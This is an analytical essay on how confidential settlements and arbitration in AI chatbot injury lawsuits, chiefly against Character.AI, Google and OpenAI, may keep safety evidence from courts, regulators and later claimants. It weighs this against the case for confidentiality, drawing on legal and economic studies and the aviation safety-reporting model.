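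That formula assumes that the defendant loses what the claimant wins. A repeat player may lose more, because the ruling will hurt it in later cases. Suppose each defeat costs a developer $30 million, three times the $10 million award. In a strong case, the claimant puts its chance of winning at 60% and the developer puts it at 30%. The claimant expects $6 million from a trial and the developer expects to lose $9 million, so they settle. In a weak case, the estimates are 35% and 5%. The claimant expects $3.5 million and the developer expects to lose $1.5 million. The $2 million gap is more than the $1.5 million they would save by settling, so this case goes to judgment, even though the estimates are 30 points apart in both cases.

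The developer may also know things the claimant does not, such as its own test results. Klerman and Lee describe models in which a well-informed defendant receives a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Defendants who know they would probably lose are more likely to accept the offer, so claimants win a smaller share of trials than they would if every dispute were tried.

Medical malpractice provides some of the best evidence, because David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of both settled and litigated claims. Only 10% of claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Other studies found different patterns. Klerman studied thirteenth-century private prosecutions from a period when judges took jury verdicts even in settled cases. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and only 37% in the settled ones. Klerman,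 Lee and a colleague found that settlements in modern New York City injury cases were almost identical in value to what claimants could expect from a trial. Settlement usually changes which cases courts see, but it does not always hide the strong ones.

Settlements also leave the public with fewer court rulings on what the law means. Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, argued that courts exist to interpret public values as well as to resolve disputes, and that they must wait for someone to bring them a case. When the parties settle, he wrote, "society gets less than what appears". He did not want to force anyone to litigate, but he doubted that claimants always consented freely, since a poor claimant may need money immediately or be unable to afford a long case. A family suing an AI developer could easily be in that position.

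### An invented example with 20 lawsuits

In a hypothetical case, 20 families sue a developer, each claiming that its chatbot encouraged a relative to self-harm. In five of the suits, the relative had very long conversations with the chatbot, and the family's lawyers have obtained an internal test showing that the chatbot's safeguards fail in such conversations. Each of these five families has an 80% chance of winning at trial. The other 15 suits involve short conversations, and each has a 20% chance. A winning family would receive $10 million. The example leaves out legal costs.

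The developer settles the five strong suits for $8 million each, their expected value at trial. The families promise secrecy and return the test results. The developer litigates the other 15 and loses three, in line with the odds. If all 20 had gone to trial, the families could have expected to win four of the strong suits and three of the weak ones, for a total of seven.

| Observer's question | From the 15 litigated suits | From all 20 suits |
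|---|---|---|
| Court: how often do these claims succeed? | 20% | 35% |
| Insurer: what does an average claim cost? | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Regulator: how many claims involve the failure in long conversations? | None | Five |

A later court will look more closely at the reasons for the 15 rulings than at the tally. No court in those cases decided what a developer owes its users once it knows that a safeguard fails, because no family had the test. An insurer that prices a new policy from the court record will charge $1.5 million too little for each expected claim, a mistake that insurers that paid the settlements will avoid.

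The regulator's error could be the largest. Suppose it thinks a product is equally likely to be defective or sound, and expects the failure to appear in 25% of claims against a defective product and 2% of claims against a sound one. If it treats the 15 litigated suits as a random sample and finds no failures, it will put the chance of a defect at about 2%. If it could also see the five settled suits, all of which involved the failure, it would put the chance above 99.9%. A regulator that knew the developer had settled the five strongest claims against it should distrust the lower estimate, but it still wouldn't know what was wrong with the product.

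These errors come from which cases the developer chose to settle. If it had settled five suits at random, families could still have expected to win 35% of the rest. If it had settled five weak claims to save trouble, families could have expected to win six of the remaining 15, or 40%, and the product would have looked worse than it was.

### How scattered outcomes become a body

Settlements form a record of outcomes only when the same people can consult them and use them to decide what to do next. Galanter assumed that settlements set no precedent, but added in a footnote that they had "a kind of precedent value" in car-accident claims, where lawyers shared the figures.

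Glover (2012), in *The Federal Rules of Civil Settlement*, argues that this has become much more common. With few trials to guide them, lawyers value claims by looking at earlier settlements, and insurers have built software to do it. One widely used program, Colossus, suggested $31,588 for a 17-year-old whom a drunk driver had severely injured and whose medical bills alone exceeded $18,000. A Montana jury awarded $105,000. In a second lawsuit, the insurer's employees testified that the program's database left out jury verdicts. Glover worries that insurers and their lawyers have a near monopoly on information about unreported settlements and can pick the examples that suit them. She cites Lauren Robel's earlier argument that repeat players gain a similar advantage from knowing the contents of unpublished opinions.

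Lawyers for claimants also learn the going price. Ben Depoorter found in a 2010 essay, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Did You Hear About The Settlement Where…?*, that news of settlements spreads among lawyers despite confidentiality agreements. News of unusually large settlements spreads furthest, and ambitious lawyers treat those settlements as a minimum for the next claim. This should help new claimants who hire a specialist. For example, the Social Media Victims Law Center represented the families who settled with the chatbot company Character.AI, according to ABC 17 News, and it has also sued OpenAI. Even if the firm cannot reveal what those families accepted, it will still know the figures when it values another claim, while a family with a local lawyer may not.

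Gossip about settlement amounts is less useful to a regulator, which needs to know what went wrong. A company's lawyers, or a law firm that handled several of the cases, can connect each amount with the evidence behind it, but a regulator that sees only the court files cannot.

*Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) models a defendant that injures two people, one after the other. The second may not realise who caused the harm unless the first case attracts publicity, so the first can demand extra money for confidentiality. In the model, confidentiality leaves the first claimant better off and the second worse off. The average claimant loses and the average defendant gains, even though the model gives claimants the stronger bargaining position. Defendants with quite different degrees of fault sign these agreements, so the existence of one does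 not show that the defendant was badly at fault.

Daughety and Reinganum also describe a case in which a court tried to estimate the financial cost of lost secrecy. Residents of two North Carolina trailer parks sued the oil company Conoco over petrol in their drinking water. Conoco settled partway through the trial, and the court sealed the agreement. A clerk then accidentally gave a reporter a copy, and the local newspaper published the main details. The court held the newspaper in contempt and based the civil penalty on how much the disclosure was likely to cost Conoco in future suits. At the time, the company was defending more than fifty similar claims around the country. An appeals court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds.

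### Who argues this about AI

No one seems to have published the full argument, which covers both settlements and safety findings. Galanter, Fiss and the economists wrote about other defendants, long before the first lawsuits over chatbots. Writers on AI have made parts of the argument.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) make the closest argument about safety findings in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. They think AI companies know much more about the technology than governments do. They expect this gap to grow if developers use increasingly capable models internally before releasing them, and they predict that most incidents will go unreported under existing laws. They do not discuss lawsuits.

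*Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists questions that settlements leave open. Courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot is a product for the purposes of strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), or whether the First Amendment protects what it writes. They must also decide, case by case, what caused a suicide. Calvert, who does not advocate the hidden-record view, thinks the First Amendment does protect chatbot output. He also expects many more lawsuits, which would give courts other chances to rule. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle without disclosing the details or admitting liability. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts them with social media firms that were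 about to go to trial.

The families' law firm issued a joint statement with Character.AI that praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety and did not complain about secrecy. The firm may well believe the praise. Few people outside the companies know more about those cases than the firm does, but a new claimant cannot count on it to publish what it learned.

### What would have to be true

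The view is right only if developers are settling the claims they would probably lose. The malpractice study makes this plausible for a well-informed defendant, but the New York study found no such pattern, and there are still few AI settlements to examine.

The view also depends on confidentiality hiding facts that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Glover cites a Federal Judicial Center study that found sealed settlements in only 0.44% of 288,846 federal civil cases. The complaint was public in 97% of the cases with sealed settlements. The study did not measure how often parties agree privately to secrecy and then dismiss the case. Still, complaints are usually public, so the hidden facts would have to emerge after the complaint is filed, such as internal test results, staff messages and records of earlier incidents.

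For this view to hold, developers would need to have safety findings that matter to users and that appear in neither their system cards nor their reports to government. Their staff would also have to rely on earlier findings and decisions when making new ones, because records that nobody relies on don't function as precedent.

The view assumes that regulators have no practical way to obtain the missing material. A legal power to demand documents may not be enough, because an agency has to know roughly what to ask for, much as a PACER user has to know that a decision exists.

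The missing outcomes would also have to change a decision. In the invented example, the five settled suits pointed to a single failure that a regulator could have told the developer to fix. If real settled claims are much like the litigated ones, a regulator who could see them would learn little that it could not already learn in court.

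## The views that regulators can see enough and that confidentiality is worth keeping

Some people reject the hidden-record view because they think regulators can already see most of what matters. Others accept that companies hide a good deal, but reject the view because they think the secrecy does more good than harm.

### Legal force and facts

The comparison with unpublished opinions may seem wrong. When judges leave an opinion unpublished, they deny it legal force as precedent but usually let everyone read the facts. A developer that keeps a test result to itself is hiding the facts, which never had legal force. On this view, the comparison makes ordinary business secrecy sound like a fault in the courts.

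The objection is right about legal force, and this limits what disclosure can achieve. Even if Character.AI published every settlement it has signed, courts would still not have decided whether a chatbot is a product. But a regulator looking for a dangerous product needs facts more than rulings. *Jones v. Gelb*, the decision that lawyers could not find, is a better comparison for that purpose, and the question is how much regulators can see.

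### What a settlement leaves in view

The public can still learn from a lawsuit that ends in a settlement. Megan Garcia had been suing Character.AI and Google in open court since October 2024 when they agreed to settle in January 2026. By then, anyone could learn that her son Sewell Setzer had died at 14, that a chatbot modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character had allegedly encouraged his suicide, and that she blamed the product's design. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* also reports that, after a series of such cases, Character.AI added parental controls and then barred under-18s from open-ended chat, changes it made without a verdict against it.

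State attorneys general can also demand documents that private parties have agreed to keep secret. In *People v Ackerman McQueen* (2020), New York's attorney general had subpoenaed an advertising agency that worked for the National Rifle Association. The agency said it would comply, but only after showing the documents to the NRA, which insisted that a nondisclosure agreement required its written consent. The attorney general asked a court to compel the agency, arguing that letting the NRA screen the documents first would endanger the office's sources and reveal its theories. The agreement was a business contract, but an attorney general could take the same approach to a settlement. Several states are suing OpenAI, so officials are willing to use their powers on AI developers.

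Discovery helps later claimants too. A lawyer who has seen a company's internal tests in one case knows what to request in the next.

### Counting sealed settlements

The best evidence that little is hidden is the Federal Judicial Center study that Glover cites. In 2002 Senator Herb Kohl of Wisconsin asked the federal judiciary to consider banning secret settlements. The judiciary's committee on civil procedure then asked the Center, the federal courts' research arm, to find out how common such settlements were.

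*Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, 2004) covered 52 of the 94 federal districts, most of them chosen at random. The researchers gathered the docket sheets of civil cases that ended there in 2001 and 2002 and searched for the word "seal", which a clerk would almost certainly use when recording a sealed document. The search found 15,043 cases. Most were false matches, because courts often seal exhibits and a company called Crown Cork & Seal was frequently in court. The researchers read 2,262 docket sheets in full and examined documents from 1,410 case files. They found 1,270 sealed settlements, or 0.44% of all the civil cases searched.

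The rate was higher in personal injury cases, at 0.82%, and ranged from zero in three districts to 3.3% in Puerto Rico. About 40% of the sealed settlements came from cases that might especially interest the public, such as those involving a defective product, a death or a public body. But 97% of the complaints were open across all the cases with sealed settlements. The researchers could see important terms in 18% of these cases, and concluded that the seal generally hid only the amount paid. The committee decided not to propose new rules.

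*The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements* (Reagan, 2006) illustrates the finding with a case that a television programme had presented as a scandal. A CVS pharmacist gave Annie Davis an anti-psychotic drug instead of the hormone drug on her prescription, and she had seizures. She sued and settled in secret. Reagan points out that the public still knew who had sued whom, what the company had allegedly done and how it had hurt her. It did not know how much CVS had paid, or what Davis and her lawyer had learned in discovery.

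The evidence from discovery matters more to a regulator than the settlement amount, because it could show whether one pharmacist made a mistake or the whole pharmacy chain had a bad procedure.

### Agreements that no court holds

The study could not count most confidential settlements because, as Reagan and colleagues acknowledge, the parties usually do not file the agreement in court. From 1997 to 2001, the courts recorded 22% of federal civil cases as settled. At that rate, sealed agreements would account for at most about one settlement in fifty.

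The study also leaves out state court cases and claims settled before anyone sues, which leave no complaint to read. Private settlements are usually secret, but less so in cases involving children, because a court often has to approve them.

Researchers rarely get to see private agreements, but William Sage and colleagues examined 124 malpractice claim files at the University of Texas System, which runs several medical campuses. Healio's *Nondisclosure clauses may facilitate unsafe medical practices* (2015) reports that 110 of the files contained nondisclosure clauses, all of which kept the amount secret. By the reported percentages, about 51 also kept the facts of the claim secret, and about 29 barred the patient from complaining to the state medical board or another regulator. The system has since stopped using clauses that keep patients from regulators, according to *Use of nondisclosure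 agreements in medical malpractice settlements*, a summary from AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare research. Findings from one hospital system can't be generalized to AI developers, but its agreements kept far more secret than the sealed federal ones seem to have.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has complained about the same problem. In a notice on settlements and court secrecy orders, NHTSA (2016) explained that it relies largely on manufacturers to report defects and that they do not always do so. In the draft of that notice, NHTSA (2015) had called evidence from private lawsuits an important resource and said that agreements to keep it from the agency were contrary to public policy. *Why secrecy matters in product liability*, a blog post from the litigation services company Esquire Solutions, quotes the agency as explaining that its investigation of a Goodyear tire was slow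 because secrecy orders and confidential settlements had stopped claimants from submitting their data. Reporters at the car site Jalopnik counted at least 41 lawsuits over the tire, but the open dockets evidently did not give the regulator the information it needed.

### What secrecy buys

The strongest case for confidentiality starts with the family's interests. A trial over a child's death linked to a chatbot could put the child's private conversations into evidence, and Setzer's included sexual ones. His parents might reasonably prefer to be paid now and left alone. Reagan adds that keeping a large payment secret can protect claimants, especially children, from people who would prey on them. Confidentiality may also increase the payment, as it does for the first claimant in Daughety and Reinganum's 2002 model.

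In *Illuminating secrecy*, Moss sets out the usual defence of confidentiality: both sides want it, it helps cases settle, it saves the courts' time and it discourages frivolous copycat suits. Moss thinks most analyses of how secrecy changes the incentive to settle have been shallow. But if companies do insist on secrecy, a ban would delay some payments to the families.

Some technical details are also dangerous to publish. A safety evaluation that records how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack is partly a set of instructions. Even after the developer fixes the fault, the method may work on another company's model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports about AI agents, suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to people who need to reproduce the fault and to courts. Standardised reports would mostly use broad categories instead of a narrative.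 The paper proposes this to protect privacy, but the same approach could keep attack methods out of public reports.

Another argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. An engineer who expects a memo to be read out in court may not write it, and a company may be reluctant to report an incident for fear of making its products look unsafe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could reduce this reluctance.

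### How aviation trades confidentiality for reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

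The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such near misses, but pilots have little reason to confess a mistake to the agency that can suspend their licences. So the FAA paid NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report. The form has a strip with the reporter's name on it, which NASA date-stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. An analyst then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA does not let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. NASA sends hazard alerts to the organisations that can fix the problems and puts selected reports in a public database.

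FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what reporters get in return. The FAA promises not to seek their reports or use them for punishment. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put a finding on record, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the reporter meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
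- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the reporter sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached. Filing a report also does not excuse anyone from other reporting duties.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February alone it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality. These numbers show that people will report under such terms, but NASA concedes that nobody can know how many crashes the reports prevent. A more concrete result is the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of flight, which drew heavily on the reports.

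NASA's aviation safety reporting system is a good argument for hiding who made a mistake while telling other pilots what happened. It is not a good argument for confidential settlements, which may hide what happened even though the complaint still names the company. Nothing in the FAA's terms for the system protects an airline from a passenger's lawsuit, and a death linked to a chatbot would resemble the accidents that the system excludes. An employee's report that a safeguard had failed in testing would be a closer match, but there are so few frontier developers that the details might reveal which one it was.

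The need for candour does not rule out mandatory reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to a European Union regulation that makes some aviation reports compulsory and others voluntary, requires identities to be removed, and applies a "just culture", which means not punishing people for honest mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU's AI rules should copy aviation by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. Without these measures, according to the paper, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

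### How secret settlements could make products less safe

Even if confidentiality helps the people who sign a settlement, it could weaken a company's incentive to make its product safer. *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models this with a monopolist that sells a product over two periods. The firm pays *t* for a technology without knowing how safe it is. The probability that a unit causes no harm is *θ*, and its average across the technologies the firm might get is *μ*.

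The firm sells to *N* customers, some of whom get hurt and complain. Only the firm sees every complaint, so only it can work out *θ* from them. It then decides whether to keep the technology for the second period or pay *t* again for a new one of unknown safety. Customers also learn *θ* under an open policy, but have to guess it from the price under a confidential one.

The firm is liable without proof of carelessness, but an injured customer must still prove that the product caused the harm. A fraction *λ* of injured customers can prove this, and the firm settles with all of them. Daughety and Reinganum assume that *λ* is lower under confidentiality because claimants cannot pool their evidence. They base this assumption partly on a lawyers' handbook, which lists this effect as an important reason defendants seek secrecy.

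The firm keeps its technology if

*θ* ≥ *μ* − *t* / (*N* × *L*), where *L* = *δ* + *λK*

Here *δ* is the cost of an injury, *K* is what the two sides together spend negotiating a settlement, and *L* is the total loss per injury. A lower *λ* reduces *L*, so the firm tolerates a more dangerous technology.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has 100,000 customers, an injury costs $1,000, and a settlement costs another $500 to negotiate. The firm's current technology harms 16% of customers. A new one would cost $7.7 million and harm 10% on average, preventing 6,000 injuries. Under openness, 80% of injured customers can prove their case, which brings the average cost of an injury to $1,400. The firm buys the new technology because the 6,000 injuries would cost it $8.4 million. Under confidentiality, only 20% can prove their case and the average cost falls to $1,100. The same injuries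 then cost $6.6 million, which is less than the price of the new technology, so the firm keeps the more dangerous one.

The firm in this model saves only on negotiating costs. Customers who expect to go uncompensated pay less for the product, so injuries cost the firm the same amount. Daughety and Reinganum therefore conclude that the firm makes the socially correct choice under both policies if only customers get hurt. If the product also hurts bystanders, their uncompensated losses do not affect the price, so the firm sets its safety standard too low under either policy, and lower still under confidentiality.

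Confidentiality also makes customers wary. A firm with a safe product charges more for it, but customers cannot verify that it is safe, so they buy less. The safest products therefore lose the most sales. Daughety and Reinganum count this as a fall in the average safety of products sold, but their measure multiplies safety by the number of units sold, so part of the fall is due to lower sales.

If claimants can prove their cases equally well with or without it, confidentiality need not reduce investment in safety, because the firm keeps and replaces the same technologies either way. But this holds only if customers can infer safety from the price. In another version of the model they cannot, so safe and dangerous products sell at the same price, and the firm keeps worse technologies under confidentiality even if claimants' ability to prove their cases does not change. That version seems closer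 to chatbots, since users can infer little about safety from a free service or a flat monthly fee.

In Daughety and Reinganum's model, a firm would pay an outside auditor to prove that it was open if secrecy did little to weaken claims against it, because its customers would then stop being wary. It would refuse openness that cost nothing only if secrecy defeated enough claims. In practice few firms, if any, commit to openness. Daughety and Reinganum suggest that most consumers were only beginning to notice secret settlements, so the settlements had not yet hurt firms.

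Defenders of confidentiality also doubt that a ban on sealed settlements would work. If courts refused to seal settlements but still enforced private promises of silence, the parties would rely on those promises, with even less oversight from judges. The Federal Judicial Center's figures suggest that most parties already do.

Daughety and Reinganum did not test their theoretical model on data, and it does not include a regulator. In the model, only lawsuits and wary customers give the firm a reason to replace a bad technology, whereas a real agency that knew *θ* could order a fix even if few claimants could prove their cases.

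### Telling a regulator in confidence

Most arguments for secrecy support keeping information from the public, but not from regulators. A regulator can read the file while a family avoids reporters and a developer keeps an attack method from criminals. Neither concern justifies a clause that stops a claimant from talking to the regulator.

Michelle Mello, who also worked on the study of settled and litigated malpractice claims, made this argument with the lawyer Jeffrey Catalano in a commentary on the Texas agreements. Stanford Law School's *SLS Professor Questions Secrecy of Some Medical Malpractice Settlements* quotes their view that patients should not have to choose between compensation and trying to prevent harm to others. They wanted states to prohibit clauses that restrict reports to regulators. They thought that clauses hiding the facts of the event should be the exception, and that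 the parties could negotiate the other terms.

A confidential report still gives the next claimant no new evidence, and the public has to trust the agency to act on the report. The legal scholar Christopher Morten describes the agency's dilemma. Publishing a company's safety secret may discourage companies from cooperating and may even break trade secrecy law, but keeping the secret may leave people unaware of a danger.

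### Four disputed points

The disagreement comes down to four points on which evidence from AI companies could change minds:

- **What settlements hide.** Sealed federal settlements seem to have hidden little more than the amount paid, while many of the Texas agreements hid the facts as well. AI settlements could resemble either.
- **What findings stay hidden.** Studies of settlements cannot show whether developers hold important safety findings that no outsider has seen.
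- **What the law already reaches.** Regulators may be able to get what they need through subpoenas and the new AI reporting laws, some of which keep the reports confidential. But they may not know what to ask for, or may depend on companies that fail to report.
- **Whether disclosure duties work.** Companies might respond by writing less down or settling before anyone sues. Industries with mandatory registers offer a way to check.

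## What confidential settlements have removed from view in AI injury cases

So far, the main AI injury lawsuits to end in confidential settlements are those that families brought against Character.AI and Google. There are only a handful of these cases, but court filings and press coverage show fairly precisely what the settlements kept confidential and what remains public.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

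Character.AI is an app for chatting with fictional characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. Google rehired both men in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology, in a deal that Nolan puts at $2.7 billion.

Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida over the death of her son. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the case, said her complaint included evidence of a chatbot posing as a licensed therapist and encouraging suicidal thoughts. In December 2024, two Texas families filed a 126-page *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). Families filed three more suits in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over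 Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would give her a remedy. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She ruled that the app could count as a product in a product liability claim, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE, which filed a brief in the case, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory. FIRE also notes that a defendant who loses such a motion has no automatic right to appeal immediately. The companies would normally have had to wait for a final judgment.

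On 6 January 2026, the parties to the Texas suit asked for a pause because they had reached a settlement, which they expected to resolve the similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). The next day, Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the suit. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports four other settled cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The families' law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, told Legal Newsline that by 13 January it had settled every claim it had filed against Character Technologies, its founders and Google over harm to children.

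The settlements were only in principle, with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability. The Associated Press (2026) reported that judges still had to approve them. In February an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of the money and complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal. On 31 July, almost seven months after the announcement, the Colorado families and the companies told judges that they had signed their agreements but were still waiting for approval of a minor's settlement, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). There seems to be no later report of an approval.

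### Why judges review children's settlements

An adult can settle a lawsuit without a judge's approval, but a child cannot validly consent to give up a claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Petition to Approve Settlement and Compromise of Minor's Claim* (2026) explains that federal judges therefore have a "special duty" to protect minors who are parties. The judge checks whether the settlement is fair to the child.

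The judge can do that without publishing the terms. In that California case, an unrelated suit against the University of California, the plaintiffs filed an *Administrative Motion to File Under Seal* (2026) covering both the settlement agreement and their petition for approval. If the judges in the Character.AI cases allow similar sealing, regulators and later claimants will not see what the families received, although the judges will.

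### What the public record kept and lost

All the complaints and Conway's ruling remain available, and nobody appears to have asked her to vacate the ruling. *May 21 decision on motion to dismiss in Garcia v. Character.A*, a page on Lawrence's Emory University site, has a free copy. Lawyers for other families can cite the ruling, although it binds no other judge.

The settlements removed the chance of an appellate ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. An appeal would have gone to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. That court leaves its opinions unpublished by default, but judges facing such a new question would probably have published their opinion.

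Both sides may have avoided an adverse precedent by settling, whereas the hidden-record view assumes that the developer is the one avoiding it. Garcia had won the only ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and she could have lost it on appeal. An appeals court that agreed with Calvert that the output is protected could have severely weakened every similar claim in three states.

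No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell Setzer's death, whether its design was defective, or whether Google shared the blame. The families' lawyers argued that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying technology at Google and left after the company refused to release a chatbot they had built. At a trial, the lawyers could have questioned Google employees under oath about why the company refused. If it refused because its own staff thought the chatbot was unsafe, regulators and later claimants would want to know.

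The agreements do not seem to have silenced the families completely. In their joint statement with Character.AI, the families promised to "continue their education and advocacy efforts". Two of the mothers, Garcia (2025) and a Texan identified by her initials, A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F.*, had already told their stories to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. It is not known whether the families may discuss internal documents they obtained from the companies, so the agreements may hide only the settlement amount or much of the evidence as well.

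### The arbitration clause

A company can also keep a claim out of court through its terms of service. Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Hearings are usually closed, and the result sets no precedent.

In the Texas case, A.F. told the senators that the company was fighting to keep her suit out of public view. The court had put one minor's claims on hold for arbitration, but the arbitrator then decided that the arbitration clause did not cover them. In October 2025 a magistrate judge let the claims resume in open court (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). The parties announced their settlement eleven weeks later.

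Arbitration delayed the family's case but hid little, because the complaint was already public and the plaintiff told the court what the arbitrator had decided. If a family went to arbitration first, there would be no court file. One arbitrator's reading of a clause does not bind the next arbitrator, so another developer, or the same one with a better-drafted clause, could still keep a case in arbitration. Some of these cases could still be counted. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data on their consumer cases, including the outcome, but no such rule covers private settlements.

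### The cases against OpenAI

By early December 2026, no news outlet appeared to have reported a settlement or a trial in any of the injury cases against OpenAI.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed about a dozen complaints in California's state courts before October 2026, and filed four more on 14 October. Many of the earlier suits are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. California uses such proceedings to put related suits from different courts before one judge, so that families don't each have to fight separately over the same documents.

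One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. It adds that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule ChatGPT allegedly designed for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

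A proposed class action filed on 13 October is about the collection of children's data and not about injuries.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of rushing out models without enough safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

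These accusations are about what the company knew, so if the cases continue, the states' lawyers will presumably demand the internal tests. A judge could still order them to keep the results confidential. Nine attorneys general might then see evidence that meets some of their needs as regulators, but the public would not see it.

OpenAI would find it difficult to prevent an unfavourable ruling by settling. Cases in nine states could end in nine different judgments, and settling with one state would leave eight others. Thomas Perez faced the same problem on a smaller scale when he removed *Magner* from the Supreme Court's docket and another case took its place. The private suits are easier to end by settling. A single agreement ended all the Social Media Victims Law Center's cases against Character.AI, and the same firm is co-counsel for the Habib family. If OpenAI reached a similar deal,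 most of the private litigation could disappear from public view within a week.

### Settlements that stay public

Settlements of similar claims against social media companies show that whether the public can see the terms can depend on who is suing. In June 2026 YouTube settled with a 15-year-old who blamed it for harming his mental health, on terms that are confidential, according to CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026). Two months later Facebook's owner, Meta, publicly settled with a group of states. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) gives the amount, over $17 billion, and describes child-safety reforms to Instagram and Facebook. Oregon's justice department posted the parties' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) on its website. The judge approved the agreement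 with 29 states the same day, but only after questioning the lawyers about its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

An attorney general sues on behalf of residents and has to show them what the suit got them. States also tend to want a consent judgment, which a court can enforce as its own order, and court orders are normally public.

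Another reason class settlements are public is that they take away the rights of people who never hired a lawyer. A federal judge must therefore order the parties to notify the class, then hold a hearing and decide whether the deal is fair. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models for downloading pirated copies of their books. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Judge William Alsup first required the lawyers to produce a full list of the books and a better claims process, then gave preliminary approval that September.

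A person who sues alone and settles gives up only their own claim. In federal court, the two sides can usually end such a case by filing a signed notice of a sentence or two.

The *Bartz* settlement was highly public, but like the *Garcia* settlement, it ended the case before an appeals court could review the trial judge's ruling. Judge Alsup had ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

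Public settlement terms may also encourage other officials to act. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta deal made the attorneys general more eager to do so, and many of the claims that eight states brought against OpenAI seven weeks later resemble the ones Meta had just resolved, though the states may well have been preparing those suits already. Nobody could have used the confidential YouTube settlement as a benchmark in the same way. The secrecy did limited damage in that litigation because another young person's case had produced a verdict three months earlier, but the chatbot cases have no such verdict.

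### What the bankruptcy may reveal

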